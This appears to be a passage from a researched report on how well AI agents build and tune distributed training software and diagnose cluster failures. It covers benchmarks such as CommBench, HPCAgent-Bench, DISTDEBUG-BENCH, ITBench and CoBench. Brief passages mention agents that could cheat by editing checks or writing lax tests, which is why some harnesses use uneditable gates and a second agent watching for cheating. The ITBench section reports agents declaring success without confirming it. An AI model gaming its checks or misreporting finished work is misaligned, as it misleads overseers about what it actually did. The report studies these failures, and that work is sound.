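| Adam's two running averages, 32 bits each | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Just holding this fills 14 GPUs with 80 GB each, leaving no room for the activations, the intermediate results that each GPU keeps until it has computed the gradients. Spreading it evenly over 64 GPUs takes 17.5 GB on each and leaves plenty of room for activations.

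Plain data parallelism keeps a full copy of the model on every GPU, so each GPU would need the full 1,120 GB of memory. The method suits small models. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which trained Portuguese language models, used it for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and switched to sharded training for one with 3.7 billion.

In sharded training, each GPU works on its share of the batch but permanently stores only a slice of the model. PyTorch's version is FSDP (fully sharded data parallel), which follows an earlier method called ZeRO. On 64 GPUs, a step begins with an all-gather, a collective operation in which every GPU sends the others its slice of the first layer's weights. Each GPU then has the whole layer, runs its data through it, and deletes the 63 slices it received. The GPUs repeat this for every layer, then go through the layers in reverse, gathering the weights again to compute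 the gradients. After each layer in this reverse pass, a reduce-scatter adds up the gradients from all 64 GPUs and gives each GPU the total for its own slice, which it uses to update that slice. If the model has 80 layers, one full layer of weights takes only about 1.75 GB.

Sharding the weights increases traffic between GPUs. If the weights take up *M* bytes, an all-reduce of the gradients moves about 2*M* bytes per GPU, while two all-gathers and a reduce-scatter move about 3*M*. The Tucano developers avoided the second all-gather by keeping the full weights after the first, which uses more memory.

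Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *X* by a matrix *W*₁, applies a simple function *f* to each number and multiplies the result by *W*₂. Two GPUs can share this work by cutting *W*₁ into left and right halves, *A*₁ and *A*₂, and *W*₂ into upper and lower halves, *B*₁ and *B*₂:

$$f(XW_1)\,W_2 = f(XA_1)\,B_1 + f(XA_2)\,B_2$$

Each GPU computes one of the two terms, and an all-reduce adds them. The next layer cannot start until the sum arrives. The standard design uses four all-reduces per layer, counting the backward pass, or 320 in an 80-layer model. Slides in Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) call the method "chatty" and recommend keeping it within one node, where the links are fast.

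Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. Only the activations at the boundary between stages have to travel, but the later stages have nothing to do until the first has finished. Engineers therefore cut the batch into micro-batches and feed them through one after another. With *S* stages and *m* micro-batches, the share of time a GPU spends idle in the simplest schedule is

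$$\text{idle share} = \frac{S-1}{m+S-1}$$

With four stages, this is 75% for a single micro-batch, 27% for eight and 9% for 32.

Large runs combine these methods. On 64 GPUs, an engineer might use tensor parallelism in groups of eight, two pipeline stages, and four copies of this setup for data parallelism. Each GPU then holds a sixteenth of the model, or 70 GB, and an 80 GB GPU would probably run out of memory when it also had to store activations. If the four copies also split the 32-bit numbers in the table among them, each GPU holds about 31 GB.

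### What an agent has to decide, and can get wrong

An agent can divide 64 GPUs between tensor, pipeline and data parallelism in 28 ways. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds context parallelism, which splits long texts between GPUs, and expert parallelism, which is for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The agent must also choose the micro-batch size, which activations to store and which to recompute, which kernels to run, and how to overlap communication with arithmetic.

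The choices interact. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework. One setting must equal 1 for tensor-parallel communication to overlap with arithmetic, but must be larger than 1 for expert-parallel communication to overlap with it. A model that uses both methods can therefore get only one of the two overlaps.

Some mistakes are obvious. If one GPU starts an all-reduce while another in its group starts an all-gather, both may wait forever (a deadlock). Mistakes that leave the run working are more dangerous, like the repeated random seed in SmolLM3, which came from tensor parallelism. Fan and colleagues describe two more. A speed option for mixture-of-experts models limits how many tokens each expert accepts and silently drops the rest. Another option appears only to make GPUs exchange gradients in a 16-bit format, but it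 also stops them from adding up gradients in 32 bits.

Even keeping track of how arrays are split across GPUs is error-prone. According to developers' notes in PyTorch's *Distributed*, PyTorch's TorchTitan training library used to allow some arrays to have a full record of how they were split while others had a partial record or none, and this ambiguity caused correctness bugs. TorchTitan now requires programmers to state how each array is split, and an optional check during development catches contradictions.

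Fan and colleagues' own system lets a coding agent tune the settings of an existing run, and has a gate that the agent cannot edit. The gate blocks settings known to change what the model learns and rejects any version whose loss at the first step differs from the original's by more than 5%. Legitimate changes moved that loss by less than 2%, while faults such as shifting the labels by one token moved it by more than 150%. The loss comparison cannot reveal a fault in the gradients, because the first loss is computed before any update to the weights. Fan and colleagues accept that subtle faults can pass, because they did not want to reject correct speedups.

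Within those limits, an agent can choose a sensible layout. One of their tests used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 H100 GPUs, close to the example above. Starting from Nvidia's published settings, the agent removed context parallelism and switched to a faster attention kernel, which raised utilisation from 36% to 46%. This took 133 GPU-hours. But the agent began with a run that already worked, which is much easier than starting with a script for one GPU.

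### Writing the communication code

Most engineers get their collective operations from a library such as Nvidia's NCCL. Communication can take up more than 40% of the forward pass when training a mixture-of-experts model, so specialists write their own operations when the library is too slow. *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 101 tasks that involve writing this communication code, ranging from setting up a connection to writing a complete all-reduce. The tests ran on Nvidia and AMD hardware, within a node and between nodes. The models filled in the missing parts of a program, and the harness compared the result with an expert's version.

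GPT-5.5 passed 57.4% of the tasks at the first attempt, but only 30.7% of its answers were both correct and at least 95% as fast as the expert's. Ma and colleagues then gave two cheaper models enough extra rounds, with error messages and timings, to match what GPT-5.5's single round had cost:

| Model | Rounds | Correct | Correct and nearly as fast as the expert, or faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One | 57.4% | 30.7% |
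| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Several | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 33.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 61.4% | 37.6% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first of the three models in a single round but last at roughly equal cost, so the single-round ranking is a poor guide to which model would make the best agent. With feedback, the correct programs from both cheaper models were on average slightly faster than the experts' programs.

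Many of the failures occurred because the models recalled details incorrectly. One task used MSCCL++, a specialised communication library, and all seven models wrote code that did not compile, mostly because they invented functions or files. DeepSeek-V4-Pro invented a different file in each of four rounds of correction. A human engineer would check the library, as would an agent with access to the source code, so these scores probably understate what agents can do. Ma and colleagues suggest giving the models the documentation.

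Other failures look more like mistakes in reasoning about execution order. In a task where some threads on a GPU produce data and others consume it, the programs from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini all let the consuming threads run first. GPT-5.5's program hung, and the other two gave wrong answers.

Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) provides stronger evidence that coordination itself is hard. It has 87 problems from training and inference software, each with a working PyTorch program that uses NCCL. The model has to replace that program with a kernel that moves data directly between the GPUs of one node. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 28 problems with one attempt each and 36 with three. Of those 36 solutions, 27 were faster than the original. With three attempts, it solved 8 of the 12 problems on context parallelism and 4 of the 9 on sharded training, but only 2 of the 17 on tensor parallelism,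 and it failed the one pipeline problem.

Weaker models mostly wrote code that did not compile, while stronger ones more often wrote code that compiled but returned wrong results or deadlocked. Together AI also ran Gemini 3 Pro as an agent with access to a terminal, the repository, tests and timings. It solved 35 problems, up from 24 with a single attempt, and stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Feedback helped it fix syntax errors and mismatched array shapes, but helped much less with errors in the order in which GPUs have to communicate.

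A few of the kernels were very good. Gemini's kernel for one step of an Nvidia reinforcement-learning program avoids gathering the full vocabulary on every GPU, and Together AI knew of no public optimised version to compare it with.

These tests date from June and August 2026, and their scores will soon be out of date. Anthropic limits how much its public models help with frontier model development, which may lower those models' scores on this kind of work.

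### Sixteen GPUs on four nodes

*ParallelKernelBench* covers only GPUs within one node, but *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, October 2026) includes a track that runs across nodes. In each of the track's 20 tasks, an agent has to spread part of a model or a training step over up to 16 AMD GPUs on four nodes. One task is an Adam update with ZeRO sharding, and another is a tensor-parallel pair of matrix multiplications like the one above. The agent writes all the communication, using AMD's counterpart to NCCL. The harness only hands out the inputs, collects the results and checks them, using inputs that the agent has not seen.

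The scoring avoids a trap in measuring how well programs scale. Suppose PyTorch takes 16 milliseconds on one GPU, and an agent's program takes 160 on one GPU and 10 on sixteen. Compared with itself, the program scales perfectly, but only because it was slow to begin with. Budanaz and colleagues therefore divide PyTorch's time on one GPU, *B*, by the number of GPUs, *P*, times the agent's time on all of them, *T*:

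$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{B}{P \times T} = \frac{16}{16 \times 10} = 0.1$$

They tested three open-weight models, all running inside the Claude Code agent. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B solved 15 of the 20 tasks, or 12 when given a page of hints about collective operations. OSS-120B solved 11 without the hints and 10 with them. The hints made no statistically significant difference, but with one run per task, only very large effects would have shown up.

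The models differed more clearly in speed than in correctness. On 16 GPUs, 8 of Qwen's 11 answers with hints beat PyTorch's distributed version, and the average speedup was 1.56. OSS-120B and Kimi-K2.7 reached 0.2 to 0.5 times PyTorch's speed. On a single GPU, Qwen's programs were 7.3 times as fast as OSS-120B's, so much of the gap between those two models does not come from communication between GPUs. Kimi's programs were about as fast as Qwen's on one GPU, which suggests that they lost most of their time when the work was spread across more GPUs.

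Qwen3.8-27B is a small model, and Budanaz and colleagues tested no proprietary ones, so stronger agents may well do better. On the other hand, PyTorch's distributed version is general-purpose code that no specialist had tuned for these tasks. Each task is also a single operation, so none requires an agent to keep a whole model's data, gradients and checkpoints consistent over thousands of steps.

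### Changing a framework, or building a new one

An engineer usually sets up a run by changing a large existing framework. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested agents on 199 changes to Scorch, which extends PyTorch and compiles its own code for array operations. Scorch doesn't distribute work over GPUs, but the difficulty is similar because a change in one place often requires matching changes in several others. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 64.8% of the tasks, up from 42.7% for the previous Claude model, Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 passed 58.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 31.7% and Qwen3-Coder 22.1%.

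To pass, an agent's version must satisfy the framework's existing tests and new tests that the agent writes itself. The existing tests are demanding, but only the agent's own tests check the new feature, so an agent that writes strict tests can fail where a careless one passes. The 31 tasks that both leading agents failed mostly required changing the compiler's structure. The agents did better on additions that fit the existing structure.

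Frameworks also differ in how hard they are to work with. Megatron-LM and another common framework, DeepSpeed, each have around 150,000 lines of code or more, compared with about 11,000 in Scorch. *PithTrain* (2026) introduces a benchmark that changes the framework while keeping the agent and task the same. It measures the resources the work takes, including GPU time for testing and debugging.

He and colleagues had agents write training frameworks from scratch, each for only one model on one type of hardware. Before the work starts, an agent runs a trusted framework such as Megatron-LM and records its intermediate results. The new framework must first reproduce these results bit for bit. A mismatch shows the agent where the fault is, which makes debugging far easier than working back from a disappointing loss curve. The agent may then reorder and combine operations for speed, as long as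 training quality stays the same. It cannot edit the checks, and a second agent looks for cheating.

The method produced seven working frameworks on Nvidia and Huawei chips, each with utilisation 4.7% to 33.2% higher than that of the framework it copied. In the version for an eight-billion-parameter model, the agent had to implement tensor parallelism on its own. When He and colleagues checked three of the frameworks in long training runs, on models with 130 million to one billion parameters, the results matched those of the originals.

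This is the best evidence that agents can build distributed training software, but the result depends on having a correct framework to copy and on optimisation advice that the researchers supplied. A team training a new kind of model may have no such framework. Wen and colleagues cite a different approach, *TrainVerify* (2025), which checks whether a distributed program is equivalent to the original.

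### Why the tests are small

Each attempt uses a lot of GPU time. Fan and colleagues gave the agent 1,880 GPU-hours to tune a model called GLM-4.5 on 128 GPUs, enough for 30 trials of the original settings. Each trial ran for only 14 training steps but took about half an hour on all 128 GPUs. In METR's kernel study, an agent could make 300 attempts at a problem. Running that many of Fan and colleagues' trials would take more than six days on 128 GPUs.

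Checking the result properly takes even more compute. To confirm that TorchTitan trains models correctly, a PyTorch engineer reproduced the first 23% of the loss curve of Olmo3, an open model. That took four days on 512 H100s, or about 49,000 GPU-hours. PyTorch describes the reproduction as a first step towards letting agents use TorchTitan for research.

A shorter comparison can mislead, because two runs with the same settings do not produce the same loss curve. Fan and colleagues applied a standard check from Nvidia's software to 702 pairs of runs with identical settings, and 151 pairs failed. They therefore report the check's result but do not use it to choose a version.

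Some faults also appear only with enough GPUs. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, one of Qwen's programs worked on fewer GPUs but failed on 16, where PyTorch's version ran without trouble. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that on 512 GPUs, part of the communication time varied from 390 to 932 milliseconds between steps, almost entirely because GPUs were waiting for the last one in their group to start. If each GPU is late in one step out of a thousand, about 1.6% of steps will be late with 16 GPUs, and almost every step will be late with the 6,144 used to train Beam.

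Sixteen GPUs are still enough to find many errors. They can combine tensor, pipeline, data and context parallelism in groups of two, and a program that confuses its groups will often fail. But some mistakes don't show up in groups of two. Many programs pass data around a ring, from each GPU to the next. In a ring of two, the next GPU is also the previous one, so a program that sends data the wrong way still works. Sixteen GPUs would also fit inside one of Beam's racks, so their traffic would not use the slower links between racks. And if a node fails about once a year, four nodes will together have about one failure every three months, so a test of this size almost never includes a hardware fault unless the researchers cause one.

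## Can agents find out why a training run or cluster has failed?

Agents can often find the faulty part of a large program from an incident report, but they tend to settle on an early theory. Few studies have tested them on failures in real training clusters. Ordinary monitoring software, which uses no language model, is a strong alternative because it can already pick out a faulty machine among thousands within minutes.

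### How often large runs fail

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed 11 months of records from two Meta clusters, covering 4 million jobs up to mid-2024. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs for 7.9 hours. For 16,384 GPUs, the researchers projected 1.8 hours. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the expected number of failures in a two-week run is

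$$\frac{336}{7.9} \approx 43 \ \text{ on 1,024 GPUs} \qquad\qquad \frac{336}{1.8} \approx 187 \ \text{ on 16,384 GPUs}$$

The projection assumes that failures rise in proportion to the number of nodes. Larger jobs on the main cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 nodes per day. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs (2,048 nodes) would have about 13 failures a day. A 1,024-GPU job would have only 12 in two weeks, not 43, so jobs of that size seem to have failed unusually often. The rate also varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 within a year, as engineers fixed old faults and new ones appeared.

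Newer figures mostly show fewer failures for the size of the job. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, counted 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites 419 failures in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, roughly a third of the older rate.

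| Source | GPUs | Average time between failures | Failures expected in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup | 504 | 78 hours | 4 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, measured | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 43 |
| Llama 3, cited by Gu and colleagues | 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 109 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, projected | 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 187 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, measured (assuming 8 GPUs per server) | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 129 |
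| Salpekar and colleagues, estimated | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 1,120 |

The last row may overstate how often failures happen. If a 100,000-GPU job failed at the same rate per server as the 32,000-GPU job, it would fail about every 50 minutes. At one failure every 18 minutes, restarting all the GPUs would take up to 10 of those minutes and leave only 44% of the time for training. To reduce this loss, Meta divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that only the group with the fault has to restart while the others keep training. This raises the share of productive time to 80%, according to Salpekar and colleagues, but it doesn't identify what caused the failures.

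### Crashes, hangs, slowdowns and silent corruption

A crash stops the run and usually leaves an error message. In a hang, every process is still alive but no step finishes. During a slowdown, the run continues at a fraction of its proper speed. Silent corruption produces wrong numbers while the run continues at full speed.

Crashes are the most common failures and the easiest to deal with. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, sorted about 55,000 incidents from three months of training jobs at the Chinese technology company. Around 72% were failures with a clear error signal, 10% were hangs, 0.8% were drops in utilisation and 0.3% produced not-a-number values. The remaining 17% were deliberate restarts, mostly to change code or data. Slowdowns are probably undercounted, because a slow run is easy to miss. Lablup cites a study of clusters with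 more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had at least one component that slowed the rest.

Failures that don't crash the job take engineers much longer to diagnose. At ByteDance, locating a fault after a crash typically took 2 to 15 minutes, but one hang took more than an hour and a half, and one case of corruption took over eight hours of stress testing. Gu and colleagues found that hangs and slowdowns made up 35% of the interruptions on a 1,000-GPU cluster but 59% of the diagnosis time. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical faults on seven servers caused 37 interruptions, and each investigation lasted from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. Engineers found the faulty server by working out which machine held that part of the model.

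The symptom of a failure doesn't reliably show whether the hardware or the code is at fault. ByteDance's largest jobs crashed 62 times in one month from illegal memory access. Engineers traced 41 of the crashes to users' code and 21 to infrastructure, such as damaged GPU memory.

### From a timeout to its cause

Hangs are especially hard to diagnose. When a collective operation takes too long, PyTorch's watchdog stops the job and reports a timeout in NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. Kokolis and colleagues warn that the GPU reporting the timeout may be working normally. It could be waiting for another GPU that never started the operation, for instance because that GPU was stuck loading data.

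Liu, Wu and Thakore (2026), in *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts*, describe a typical case in which the watchdog stopped a job during all-reduce number 812. Each GPU numbers its collective operations, and the records showed that most GPUs were waiting in operation 812, a handful were still at 811, and one had not started any collective operations recently.

A failed network link could explain the timeout, but the odd GPU is a better clue because its processor was in a different phase of the training step from the others. It had either stalled or taken a different path through the program. To find out which, the engineer searches the records for the earliest point where the GPUs differ. They all behave alike up to a certain step. In the next step, the odd GPU leaves early and never reaches the point where it should share its gradients.

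The root cause is in the code for that step, not in NCCL or the network. The code contains a condition that can be true on one GPU and false on another. For example, it might skip a batch with unusual content, or catch an error on one GPU and carry on. The fix is to synchronize the condition across GPUs, so that either all of them leave the step or none does.

### What ordinary software already does

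Conventional tools can now do the early part of this search automatically. Salpekar and colleagues describe Meta's tool, which collects records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, the tool maps which collective operations are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the ones blocking everything. It then does the same for the GPUs inside those operations. Each analysis takes less than 5 seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs.

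The engineers tested the tool by causing about 1,500 hangs in jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases, and in the rest it produced a short list that included the right one. The test didn't cover slowdowns, corruption or faults that nobody thought to inject. Identifying the server is also not always enough to explain the failure.

CCL-D, from Gu and colleagues at Ant Group and several universities, also counts the individual sends and receives inside each operation. It then uses simple rules to tell the types of hang apart. If a GPU's operation counter has not advanced, that GPU never joined the operation. If all the GPUs joined but some are not stuck, those ran a different operation. If all are stuck, the GPU with the fewest sends or receives probably has a hardware fault.

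For slowdowns, CCL-D compares how long the GPUs spend in one operation. A GPU that arrives late spends the least time there, because the others have been waiting for it. The software calculates

$$P = \frac{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}{T_{\max} - T_{\text{base}}}$$

where $T_{\max}$ and $T_{\min}$ are the longest and shortest times any GPU spent in the operation and $T_{\text{base}}$ is the normal time. Suppose the normal time is 10 milliseconds and one GPU arrives 50 milliseconds late. It spends 10 milliseconds in the operation and the others spend 60, so *P* is 50/50, or 1, which points to slow computation on the late GPU. If the network is slow instead, all the GPUs might spend between 58 and 60 milliseconds, and *P* falls to 2/50, or 0.04.

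Gu and colleagues ran CCL-D for a year on a cluster of 4,000 GPUs and compared the month before they introduced it with a month afterwards. In the earlier month, engineers took an average of 47 hours to locate the source of each of four hangs and 74 hours for each of four slowdowns. In the later month, CCL-D took about 6 minutes for each of 18 hangs and about 2 minutes for each of 10 slowdowns. The two months had different faults, so the comparison isn't controlled, but a difference of several hundred times is unlikely to be due to chance.

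ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, often skips diagnosis. Wan and colleagues would rather remove a few healthy machines than leave thousands of GPUs idle while someone looks for the faulty machine. When a job hangs, the system collects a stack trace from every process, which lists the functions the process is running. It treats the largest groups of matching traces as healthy, then finds the group of machines that the remaining processes share and removes all of it. In a 9,600-GPU job, that can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. In one case, ByteRobust removed six machines and training resumed, but engineers needed several more days of testing to learn that two of the six had defective cores.

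If there is no obvious suspect, the system runs hardware tests, restarts the job, and then goes back to an older version of the code. As a last resort, it replays a smaller version of the job on separate groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, corrupts data. The system first splits them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the replay fails in the group 12 to 15. It then regroups them by taking every sixth machine, and the replay fails in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19. Machine 13 must be the faulty one because it is the only machine in both failing groups.

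In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, only 1.2% of failures needed a replay. Removing a machine that had failed a live check resolved about a third of failures, and a plain restart resolved another 23%. A three-month job spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

Restarting does not always work, though. Lablup studied 12 series of automatic restarts, 73 attempts in total, and only four series ended in a working run. Manual recovery did worse, succeeding 12.5% of the time. The cluster in that study also had a storage bottleneck that appeared with about 60 nodes but not in tests with two to four, and five organisations had to pool their monitoring data to explain it. At ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic program caught only about 70% of silent corruption faults, and ByteRobust took an average of 71 minutes to resolve a failure that produced not-a-number values.

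An agent has to improve on conventional diagnostic software to be useful. An agent that takes five minutes to name a faulty server adds little if a conventional program can do so in five seconds. Agents can help more when diagnosis requires reading unfamiliar code, combining evidence from several systems or explaining a fault that no rule covers.

### Agents on training clusters

The first attempts used a language model mainly as an adviser with access to tools. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Cluster Resilience*, gave an agent the cluster's alerts and logs, a set of diagnostic programs and a searchable collection of past problems from GitHub. On 150 written questions about cluster faults, the agent did better than ordinary open models. In a simulated incident, they slowed down one GPU, and the agent found and resolved the problem within minutes. They say a senior engineer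 with conventional detection software would have needed nearly an hour.

This was one planted fault of a simple kind. CCL-D now identifies throttled GPUs as well, without a language model.

Later work uses real incidents. *TSGuard* (2025) describes a system that extracts diagnostic steps from engineers' past on-call records and applies them to problems reported by cloud customers running AI workloads. It answers the customer immediately where possible and otherwise writes an incident report for the engineers. A survey, *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), calls this the most direct evidence of diagnosis by language models in this setting. The survey found little other evidence. *ARGUS* (2026), for example, presents software that traces training on more than 10,000 GPUs, but the survey describes its connection to agents as work in progress. CoBench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A provide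 separate evidence from engineering problems inside AI companies.

Liu and colleagues describe an agent that searches for the cause of an NCCL timeout. It can see the records of collective operations from every GPU, the stack traces, the logs and the source code. It groups the GPUs by behaviour, finds the earliest point where their behaviour differs, reads the code at that point and proposes a cause. A conventional PyTorch tool already lists where the GPUs differ. The agent adds an explanation of why they differ, which is the slow part of debugging. Liu and colleagues say that people take hours, days or even weeks to debug such a timeout.

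They say the agent can find the root cause "with a little directional support", but they don't report how often it succeeds or how often its explanations are wrong. An engineer still confirms the cause and writes the fix. The account is good evidence that the method is useful to them, but weak evidence of how reliable it is.

How much such an agent can help also depends on how many hangs begin in the code. Liu and colleagues say that nearly all NCCL timeouts happen because GPUs start mismatched operations. Gu and colleagues attribute 71% of hangs to GPUs that missed an operation or ran a different one, and the other 29% to hardware. At ByteDance, 21 of 26 hangs in the largest jobs came from infrastructure and five from users' code. An agent could not have found a broken GPU or a network fault by reading the training program, but it might have done so with access to hardware tests.

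### Tunnel vision

The largest careful test of diagnosis from source code uses general distributed software rather than training clusters. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real bugs from 11 systems, including ZooKeeper, which keeps groups of servers in agreement, and Ray, which distributes Python programs over many machines. The agent gets the original incident report, any logs or stack traces that came with it, and the code from before the fix. It must name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people labelled the correct blocks for each bug using the historical fix, which the agent cannot see.

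The main score is block coverage, the share of the correct blocks that the agent finds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 72.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 71.8% and GPT-5.5 70.0%. These scores are too close to rank the three models. The much older o4-mini reached 42.1%. GPT-6 Astra averaged nine tool calls per attempt, while GPT-5.4 averaged 25 and scored 66.6%.

The agents were better at finding the right area than the exact fault. GPT-6 Astra found 86% of the correct files, but more than half of the blocks it named were wrong. An engineer would have to check about three suspected blocks for each bug.

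The quality of the report made a large difference. GPT-6 Astra's coverage was 94.8% when the report included the name of the faulty function but no usable stack trace, and 65.6% when it included neither a stack trace nor the name of any faulty function or file. Reports of the second kind, which made up 42 of the 120, are the closest to a bare NCCL timeout.

Jiang and colleagues call the typical failure "tunnel vision". In one ZooKeeper bug, servers held different data after electing a new leader. Much of the bug report was about elections, so agents often searched only the election code, where they could build a coherent but wrong explanation. The actual fault was in a shutdown routine that kept old data in memory.

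Small early choices could decide whether an agent found the cause. In another ZooKeeper case, agents opened the same log file in both successful and failed attempts. In the successful attempts, they searched it for "Exception" and found the crucial error. In the others, they read particular lines or searched for election messages, and missed the error. Repeated attempts by GPT-6 Astra gave clearly different diagnoses for 12% of the bugs.

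Agents sometimes changed direction, but they usually failed when they did. In only 26 of the 124 attempts that the researchers could analyse, the agent's final answer lay outside the first two files it opened. Nine of those 26 attempts succeeded (35%), compared with 71 of the other 98 (72%). Some of the gap must come from harder bugs, since agents are more likely to start in the wrong place on those. Most of these attempts came from older models, so the newest ones may recover more often.

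Every case in the benchmark has a fault in the code, and Jiang and colleagues excluded failures that people fixed by changing a setting. An agent on a real cluster would first have to find out whether the code was at fault, which the benchmark doesn't test.

### Declaring success without checking

ITBench tests the operating side of the job. In its reliability tasks, an agent investigates an outage in services run by Kubernetes, software that starts and manages programs across many servers. The agent can query alerts, logs and measurements. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, examined 310 attempts by three models. They scored each on recall, the share of the true causes that appear in its answer:

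| Model | Average recall | Types of error per failed attempt | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | Stops without confirming its explanation |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | Stops too soon, or doesn't recognise when it has finished |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | Forgets earlier evidence and compounds its errors |

Recall is a generous measure here, because a model could list several possible causes and lost nothing for the wrong ones.

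Faulty checking was the strongest predictor of failure across all three models. Gemini 3 Flash often found the right signals but stopped before comparing them with the state of the system. Kimi K2's actions did not match its reasoning in 92% of its failures. It often worked out the correct next step and then ran an irrelevant command. It also strayed from the task in about a quarter of its failed attempts, often by debugging its own investigation scripts after a minor error.

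These models are no longer the strongest, but the tasks remain difficult. *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites a newer version of the benchmark, ITBench-AA, on which frontier models score below 50%.

Sebin and colleagues recommend that a separate program require evidence, such as a cleared alert, rather than letting the agent decide when it has finished. Such evidence is harder to get for an intermittent hang, because a run that works for an hour after a fix might have worked that long without it. Liu and colleagues have their agent propose small checks at the suspected point in the code, such as one that stops the job immediately if the GPUs make different decisions. If the explanation is right, a random timeout then becomes an immediate error with a clear cause.

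### Naming the cause and repairing the system

An agent that can diagnose a failure correctly may not be able to repair it safely, and most of the tests cover only diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues tested repair on only six bugs. The repairing agent edited the faulty block in 50% of attempts with a good diagnosis, 11% with no diagnosis, and 0% with a poor one.

The best evidence on repair comes from cloud services. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems and scored diagnosis and repair separately. A language model judged each written diagnosis against a nine-question checklist, and agreed with a human expert in 95% of 100 sampled cases. A program scored the repair by checking whether the fault was gone and the services were healthy again.

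The agents succeeded at 38% to 73% of diagnoses and 40% to 79% of repairs, depending on the agent and model. They did well on faults in applications but much worse on faults in lower layers, such as the operating system or hardware. They also did much worse on failures with several causes, often explaining only part of the problem. Unrelated disturbances, such as a program that briefly crashed and recovered, could mislead them. These weaknesses matter for training clusters, where hardware faults are common and minor errors fill the logs. The models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

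Restoring service is only part of a safe repair. InfraBench, by Gao and colleagues, also checks whether the repair lasts, whether it damages neighbouring systems and whether the agent finishes the follow-up work after an incident. In tests of 18 combinations of agent and model, the agents often got the system working again but left follow-up work undone.

None of these studies let an agent repair a large training run in progress. Shi and colleagues' test with a slowed GPU comes closest, but it was a simulation. The risk depends heavily on the kind of repair. Removing a healthy machine by mistake does little harm when spares are available, so ByteDance lets its software do it automatically. Changing the training code is riskier, because an incorrect change could spoil weeks of training without stopping the run.

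ByteDance's engineers have a partial safeguard for this. After changing the code to make it faster, they sometimes rerun the last several training steps to confirm that the loss is identical to the last bit. The same test could check an agent's repair if the repair was only meant to stop a hang or a slowdown. But it can't confirm a repair to a faulty gradient calculation, because that repair is supposed to change the loss.

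## How do agents do on engineering problems taken from inside AI companies?

CoBench is a private benchmark of hard problems that Anthropic's staff once had to solve. It is closer to real troubleshooting than the public tests of diagnosis. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's best internal model found the cause of about 63% of the problems. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would find the cause of at least 85%.

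### How CoBench works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, describes the method. Each problem is one that Anthropic's engineers solved. The model gets a snapshot of the company's codebase, logs, internal messages and documents from before the answer was known. It investigates and writes a diagnosis of the root cause. Another language model grades the diagnosis with a rubric that compares it with the cause the engineers found.

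In an invented example, a training run slows by a third on a Monday afternoon, and on Wednesday an engineer discovers that a code change from Monday morning makes every process reread a large index file before each batch. A snapshot from Monday evening would contain that change among hundreds of others, the logs of the slow run, and some messages in which engineers blame the network. A model has found the root cause if it names the code change. The rubric has to be strict enough to reject an answer like "the storage system is overloaded", which is true but describes a symptom.

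The difficulty depends on when the snapshot is taken. By Tuesday, someone might have written that the network was fine, which would save the model a long detour. Messages can also mislead, as the bug report about elections did in Jiang and colleagues' ZooKeeper case. A CoBench snapshot covers much more than the single codebase that agents searched in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, so the model has to work out which records matter.

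### The scores so far

The first public scores appeared in August, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives them as follows:

| Model | CoBench score | Points below 85% |
|---|---|---|
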